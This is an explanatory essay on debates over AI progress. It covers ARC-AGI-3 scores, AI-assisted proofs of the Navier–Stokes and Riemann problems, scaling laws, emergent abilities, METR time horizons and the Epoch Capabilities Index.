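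TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison still shows an eightfold rise. The headline overstates the harness's role, because Astra still had to work out the rules from the record the harness kept.

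The 62.7% score measures how well Astra learns a new game when its own notes are its only memory. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The 99.9% score measures what Astra can do in the system OpenAI built around it, which is closer to what a customer would use. There, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, and it acknowledges that they have lost it. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published.

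This result is serious evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat familiar skills. It is less decisive under Chollet's full definition, because the number of actions measures only the experience gained during the game. Astra had already had an enormous amount of training, some of which may have involved similar puzzles. Human players also had years of prior experience, but nobody has a good way to compare the two.

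ARC Prize, for which Chollet reviewed the analysis, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It calls Astra progress towards this, but the games have fixed rules, definite goals, and actions that always have the same effect in the same situation. LeCun's objection still stands for much the same reason. Astra's notes contained compact models of each game, with the position of every object and the effect of every control. A language model can therefore build a model of a small artificial world, but a real setting such as a kitchen is much harder to describe in that form.

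### Navier–Stokes

Goertzel's claim suggests a different test. If language models are confined to what people already know how to do, they should fail at problems that need new ideas, of which mathematics has many. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes how quickly AI then advanced. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had, for the first time, resolved a somewhat famous problem, a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Several independent mathematicians have verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I.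 Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The September result concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stays smooth, or whether the equations allow its speed to become infinite in a finite time, known as a blowup. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a blowup can happen. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began a week earlier.

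OpenAI's researchers chose the problem and organised the search. According to OpenAI, they gave some groups of agents the versions that required a proof of smoothness and gave others the versions that required a disproof. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents resolved the Euler question in about 50 hours. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

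According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had seen how to break the equations before the agents did, through a part that others often overlooked. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been developing their approach for about a year with Alpöge and Anthropic's models, and on 15 August he and Alpöge proved a blowup for the Euler equations. Their work was unpublished when OpenAI made its announcement, which led to a dispute over credit.

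OpenAI released its proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two different proofs. The result is therefore probably sound, but mathematicians who read the paper may be studying an argument that no software has checked.

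OpenAI's proof allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force. The claim depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero at the negative even integers, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below any given number very accurately. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

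*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes long passages from Alpöge's note on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach, which joined two ideas that already worked together in a simpler problem. The approach descends from an argument by Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis in a different number system. Stepanov's argument relies on how many times a function reaches zero at the same point, which mathematicians find by differentiating the function. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

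Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says the collaboration took about six weeks. An earlier attempt by Claude in August failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a lesser result about the zeta function, which Anthropic published.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it a day later after four checks:

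- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof-checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The third check confirms that Alpöge didn't prove an easier statement by mistake. Anthropic went public that same week and had a lot to gain from the announcement, but repeating these checks doesn't require trusting the company. The checks cover the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version.

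Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts of the proof Claude worked out, and he released no full explanation for human readers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several complaints about this. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why", which the proof leaves unanswered. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, is an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages.

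### What the critics can still claim

The proofs seriously weaken the simplest form of Goertzel's argument. Nobody had put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the internet, so no model could have copied one. A defender could reply that the internet is full of proofs, and that writing another is a familiar kind of task even when the answer is new. But to save the claim this way, the defender has to widen the closed scope until it includes most of mathematical research.

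It is still uncertain how new the ideas in the Riemann proof are. In October an unreleased OpenAI model had proved a weaker relative of the hypothesis, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this earlier proof combined many things people had already tried. On a first look, he thought the Riemann proof used quite different ideas. The same question arises over OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. That proof resolves half of another Millennium problem and builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the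 job by the 1990s. He knows of no such groundwork for the other half and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". If AI soon proves that half too, it will be harder to argue that models only complete what people have begun.

Marcus's forecast that scaling was running out looks poor if he meant that AI as a whole would stall. It is harder to judge as a claim about pre-training alone, since developers have also changed how they train models afterwards and how much computing the models use to answer. He can also claim some support from the proofs. Lean is a system of explicit symbols and exact rules, so a language model that proposes steps for Lean to check is a hybrid of the general kind he recommends. But the language model supplied many of the ideas, while Lean only checked the argument, and Marcus had not expected the language model to contribute so much.

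When Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus responded by citing the ten tasks he had set with Brundage, the AGI Society notes. Understanding AI similarly says that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a model that can prove the hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on anything with a definite test, which he thinks includes improving AI. These two positions are compatible because planning a wedding has no such test.

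### Learning after training

The objection that has weakened least is that language models don't learn from experience once training ends and developers fix their parameters. During a task, a model can use whatever is in its context, the text it is currently processing. But its parameters don't change, and anything it worked out is lost when the task ends unless someone has saved it. This is why Bostrom compares working with AI to working with a recruit who is always on their first day, and why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing memories.

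Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't answer this objection, because the benchmark tests learning within a single game. After a thousand games, Astra would start the next one with no more skill than it had at the start of the first, unless it could read notes from the earlier games. The gap between its two scores gives some idea of how much worse a model can do when it has only its notes to rely on.

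Optimists reply that good enough records could make up for fixed parameters, and the Riemann project is their best example. Claude could contribute to six weeks of work partly because mathematicians can write down everything that matters. Each step that Lean accepts goes into a file that any later step can use, and the finished library has 175,187 such files. Much of what people learn at work is harder to record. For example, an experienced nurse may recognise which patients play down their pain without being able to say how.

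Developers could instead let a model's parameters keep changing as it works. But neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material, and the changes also raise a safety problem, because the model is no longer quite the one its makers tested. If continual learning develops smoothly out of the current method, as Genewein and colleagues think it might, the critics will have been right that something was missing but wrong that adding it required a break with language models. A direct test of continual learning would be to put a model in one office for a month, take away its notes, and see whether it does the job better than on its first day.

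## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Both people who expect a break with the present method and people who expect smooth progress cite what happens when developers make a language model larger. The model's average error in predicting text falls along a curve that researchers can plot in advance. But its score on a particular task may stay near zero through several sizes and then rise sharply at the next. Much of the argument about sudden abilities is over how these two patterns are related.

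### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure its error, researchers run it on text outside its training data and look up the probability it gave to each token that followed. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. This average has several names, including loss, cross-entropy and log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If a model is given the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the negative logarithm is 0.69. At 5%, it is 3.0.

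*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, is the same kind of law with a floor, c, added.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the two things that computing power pays for, a bigger network and more text:

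L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making both N and D ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. This halves the part of the loss that training can remove, but the total falls by only 6%. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 14% to 16%.

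The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because some things in a text can't be predicted, such as which name an author will choose for a character. Nobody can observe this floor directly. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024, they estimated it at 1.82.

### What OpenAI could and couldn't forecast

OpenAI tested such a law at full scale when it forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made this forecast from small models that used up to a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Its forecast for the HumanEval programming problems extrapolated less far, from models that used up to a thousandth.

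For the coding forecast, OpenAI didn't extrapolate the pass rate itself. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these, and fitted

−average log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are constants. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts therefore still supplies useful information, although on an ordinary test it would probably just fail.

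The method fails when a small model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and the chart it published covers 23 problems in one group. It also warned that the pass rate on a single problem sometimes falls as models grow.

So OpenAI could forecast average performance on tasks that much smaller models already did occasionally. This impressive result doesn't extend to what people mean by new abilities, which are tasks that small models seem unable to do at all. Hindsight Neglect was even harder to forecast, because the small models' results suggested the wrong trend.

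### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. The paper plotted scores on various tasks against training computation for several model families, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM.

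GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than chance, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3's developers had wondered whether its design was the reason. PaLM, which has the same general design but 540 billion parameters, did better than chance.

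A simple calculation shows how a curve like this can arise without any jump inside the model. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and an error in one step doesn't affect the others. The model completes the task with probability p¹⁰. For five imaginary models of increasing size:

| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps in ten | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
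| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two models, accuracy per step rises by 30 points, but success on the whole task rises by only 11. Between the second and the fourth, accuracy per step rises by 15 points and success on the whole task by 49. Someone who plots accuracy per step therefore sees steady improvement, while someone who plots success on the whole task sees an ability that seems to appear suddenly. Both plots describe the same five models, and either curve can be calculated from the other.

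Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way answers are scored explains many of the reported jumps. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems. When they scored an answer as correct only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they instead counted how many changes would make the answer correct, the same answers showed gradual improvement.

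The number of test questions also matters. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and his co-authors used more questions, they found that the small models' accuracy was low but above zero.

They then looked at the BIG-bench tasks on which other researchers had reported emergence. More than 92% of the cases appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model ranked the right option first. They also deliberately made ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing an all-or-nothing score, though nobody had claimed that these networks had emergent abilities.

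Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and called it incomplete, because some of the jumps they found were on tasks that involve a single choice, with no ten steps to multiply together. But scores on single-choice tasks can also jump when the model changes gradually. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 40%, 20% and 10%. It picks the 40% option and gets the question wrong. If a slightly larger model still gives the right option 30% but gives the wrong ones 24%, 23% and 23%, it picks the right one. The score on that question goes from zero to full marks even though the probability of the right answer hasn't changed.

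The scoring-rule reply is convincing about what happens inside many models, but the steep curve is still real. A company that wants software to file a ten-part tax return has little use for nine correct parts if finding the mistake takes an accountant as long as doing the return. For that company, almost all the value comes between the second row of the table and the last. But a draft with one error is still useful to a programmer who can see at once which line of code has failed.

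A smooth measure doesn't automatically give a forecast either. To predict when a model will file the return correctly 60% of the time, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the job has, how accurate current models are at each one, and how that accuracy grows with computing power. They would also have to allow for models that check their work and catch errors, since the p¹⁰ formula no longer fits them. The right smooth measure is much easier to find after the ability has appeared.

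### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Some jumps remain visible on smooth measures, including one that happens during training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor", for example, they help the model to complete the name when "Mrs" appears again. These parts form within a short stretch of training, and as they do, the model becomes much better at using earlier text. The change appears as a bump in the loss curve, so the choice of scoring rule can't be responsible.

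In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes by their loss. On some benchmarks, including MMLU, all the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with scores that give partial credit. The result supports the idea of thresholds, but in loss rather than number of parameters, so a small model trained for long enough can reach the same threshold as a large one.

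Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation that partly supports both sides. Training begins from random numbers, so developers who train the same model twice get somewhat different results. On artificial tasks that required small models to handle longer inputs than they had trained on, the results fell into two clusters. Some runs learned a general rule and did well, while others didn't and did badly. Larger models did better mostly because a larger share of their runs ended up in the good cluster, not because every run improved slightly.

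The probability of a good run could therefore rise smoothly even though each run either succeeded or failed. A company can afford to train its largest model only once or a few times. If the chance of learning some general rule rose from 20% to 60% between two generations, the company might well see the first model fail and the second succeed. The jump in ability would be real, but repeating both runs many times would reveal a gradual trend. Zhao and colleagues also found signs of this in language models' results on MMLU, though most of their evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks.

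### How often other technologies have jumped

Evidence from inside neural networks does not rule out some jumps, so it is useful to know how common jumps are in other technologies. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, searched the history of technology for them and measured each one by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented. For example, if a machine's speed record had risen by 1 km/h a year and a new design then raised it by 50 km/h at once, that would be a 50-year discontinuity.

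The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress in at least one of them. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the discovery in 1987 of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people regard as the breakthrough for modern AI, was not among the ten.

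Several of the ten showed a jump on a measure that mattered little. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells to a height of 40 kilometres, about six times the previous record, but was not a military success. A sudden advance is easier to achieve in one feature than in overall usefulness, and a leap on one AI benchmark may likewise come with little gain in usefulness.

Other jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Before 1919, aeroplanes could fly much faster than ships could sail, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. When one finally had the range, the record for the fastest crossing improved enormously, although aircraft had been getting better fairly steadily. AI could produce this kind of jump if it had to reach some minimum reliability before anyone could leave it to do a job alone.

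AI Impacts deliberately looked at trends where it suspected a discontinuity, so finding ten events in 38 trends doesn't mean that about a quarter of technologies jump. The forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated the rate across technologies in general at 24%, which is higher than people who think progress is nearly always continuous might expect.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky and Christiano, argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Nuclear weapons relied on new physics, and he saw nothing comparable ahead in AI. Researchers had also been working on AI for 60 years, so they had probably found many of the easy improvements. His third reason was that a jump near human level is more specific, and so less likely, than a jump at any point in the technology's history. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because people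 who expect a missing ingredient think something comparable does lie ahead.

Shah later led *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025. The paper bases its safety plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that AI's general capabilities won't leap when computing power and research effort rise gradually. If this holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without needing methods that would work on an AI far beyond any they have seen.

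DeepMind's assumption is about how capabilities grow with inputs, not with calendar time. DeepMind explicitly allows for AI speeding up its own development, in which case the inputs could grow very quickly. The assumption also concerns general capabilities, so a sudden gain in one narrow skill wouldn't contradict it. Christiano defines slow takeoff in years, so progress could satisfy DeepMind's assumption without meeting his definition.

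### OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the data that come closest to testing these ideas on the best models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model whose mathematics surprised the company about 0.76. The typical probability assigned to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These small gains per token multiply over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

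Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss series for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Progress was less even than the first line suggests. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is as much as the line falls in more than three and a half years, but progress then levelled off. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

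A break this sharp looks like the discontinuity that believers in smooth progress said was unlikely. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to more ordinary causes, long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to AI automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar explanation. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, starting with a model released around March 2026. By then, gw writes, it also had spare computing power, which allowed several larger runs in quick succession.

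If that is right, the break came from a delay in the inputs. Loss might follow a smooth curve when plotted against computing power instead of release dates. Raschka would like to see that plot, but OpenAI hasn't published one. Until it does, the series can't confirm or refute DeepMind's assumption.

The way the scores were measured may also partly explain the level stretch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model no better than GPT-4 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so a flat line could hide real improvement. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape is an artefact, and the held-out set is small. But the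 tokenizer change at GPT-4o can't by itself explain a steep fall that began nearly two years later.

The largest omission is everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki in December with a loss curve for Anthropic, where he is now chief science officer. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be straight after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

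| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki himself acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

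The break in the loss does not appear in the benchmark trend either. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public version of the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. A sudden change in one smooth measure can therefore coincide with steady progress on another.

These figures change what it means to say that abilities appear as models grow. Pachocki says GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively. OpenAI then trained models directly to reason this way, and o1, released in 2024, had about the same loss as GPT-4. o1 was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics, but the improvement came from a new way of using a base model that was hardly any better at prediction.

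OpenAI also doesn't know how much of its code is unpredictable in principle, which sets a floor on the error any model can reach. Without knowing the floor, it can't say how much of the avoidable error its models have removed. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about a quarter of it if the floor were 0.3, and about half if the floor were 0.6. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, and each small gain to bring a larger increase in intelligence.

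He nevertheless thinks the measure marks real thresholds. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and he says groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model at 0.76. The scoring-rule reply applies here. A proof with one unrepaired gap doesn't settle a problem, so steady improvement in each step could have produced the sudden run of solutions. Scores for the earlier models' partial attempts would help to show whether it did, but OpenAI hasn't published them. Pachocki accepts that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and Yudkowsky made the same point when the figures came out.

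Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, a developer would reduce loss from 0.76 to that range in roughly five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

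## How fast the best models have improved since GPT-4

Pachocki's loss figures can't show how finished models from different companies compare. For that, researchers need a test that stays hard enough for years, and most benchmarks don't. GPT-4 was already near the top of MMLU's scale in 2023, with 86.4%, so the small gains that followed, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, are poor evidence that progress had almost stopped. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

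Two measures have a wider range. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale. On both, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than before.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times skilled professionals, whom it pays to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a few seconds. Speeding up a tool for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips takes about eight hours. The hardest task in the suite that METR used until November 2026 took about 30 hours. METR records the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person completes a task in an hour and another in four, it records two hours.

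METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR explained that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

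The last stage is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 1/2. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 0.8, which equals h / 2^(1.39/β).

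METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, show how far apart the two can be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. Those two numbers fix β at about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The rest of the curve follows:

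| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The curve is this shallow because tasks that take people the same amount of time vary in difficulty for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

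Which horizon matters depends on whether someone checks the work. A 50% success rate can be enough for someone who reviews every result, but not for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Requiring a 95% success rate would limit Opus 4.5 to tasks of about two minutes, by a rough estimate from the curve above. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

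The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean how long an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. METR wants long tasks to be like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

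### From four minutes to a working week

Lee lists METR's estimates for the leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, but could give only a lower limit for its horizon because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using then. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a new set of tasks that METR introduced on 20 November 2026.

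| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Approximate doubling time since earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | 4 months (from Opus 4.6) |

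If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 600-fold since GPT-4. That is a little over nine doublings in 42 months, or one every four and a half months.

Each doubling time in the table is calculated from a pair of models, so one bad estimate affects two doubling times. METR instead fits a line through many models, and the result depends heavily on where the line starts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. All three can be right because progress sped up, and a longer line averages the recent years with the slower ones before them.

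By then METR was running out of hard tasks. In its progress report for February 2026, it called the expanded set nearly saturated. Adding longer tasks would be expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee also doubted that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks to do it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results on a new suite of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one. It also has more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these. According to The Information's summary of the main result, relayed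 in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish, known as the time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months.

The difference between that rate and METR's original estimate of seven months compounds over time. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 11, so a 40-hour horizon would become about 430 hours, or eleven working weeks. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of 102 to about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work by one person.

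Results since the spring favour the faster rate. In April, Lee calculated that models would reach week-long tasks some time in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. On METR's new figures, a model released in September 2026 had already reached them.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI built the ECI to compare models that never took the same tests. Suppose models X and Y both took an easy benchmark, and Y and Z both took a hard one. Y's two results show how much harder the second benchmark is, so X and Z become comparable too. Epoch does this for many models and benchmarks at once by fitting a curve much like METR's:

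expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch chooses the values of all three that best match the published scores. It therefore estimates difficulty from the models' own results, whereas METR bases it on how long people take to do a task. As a result, an ECI score compares a model with other models but not directly with people.

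| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year compared with about 8. It has since put the rate at 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

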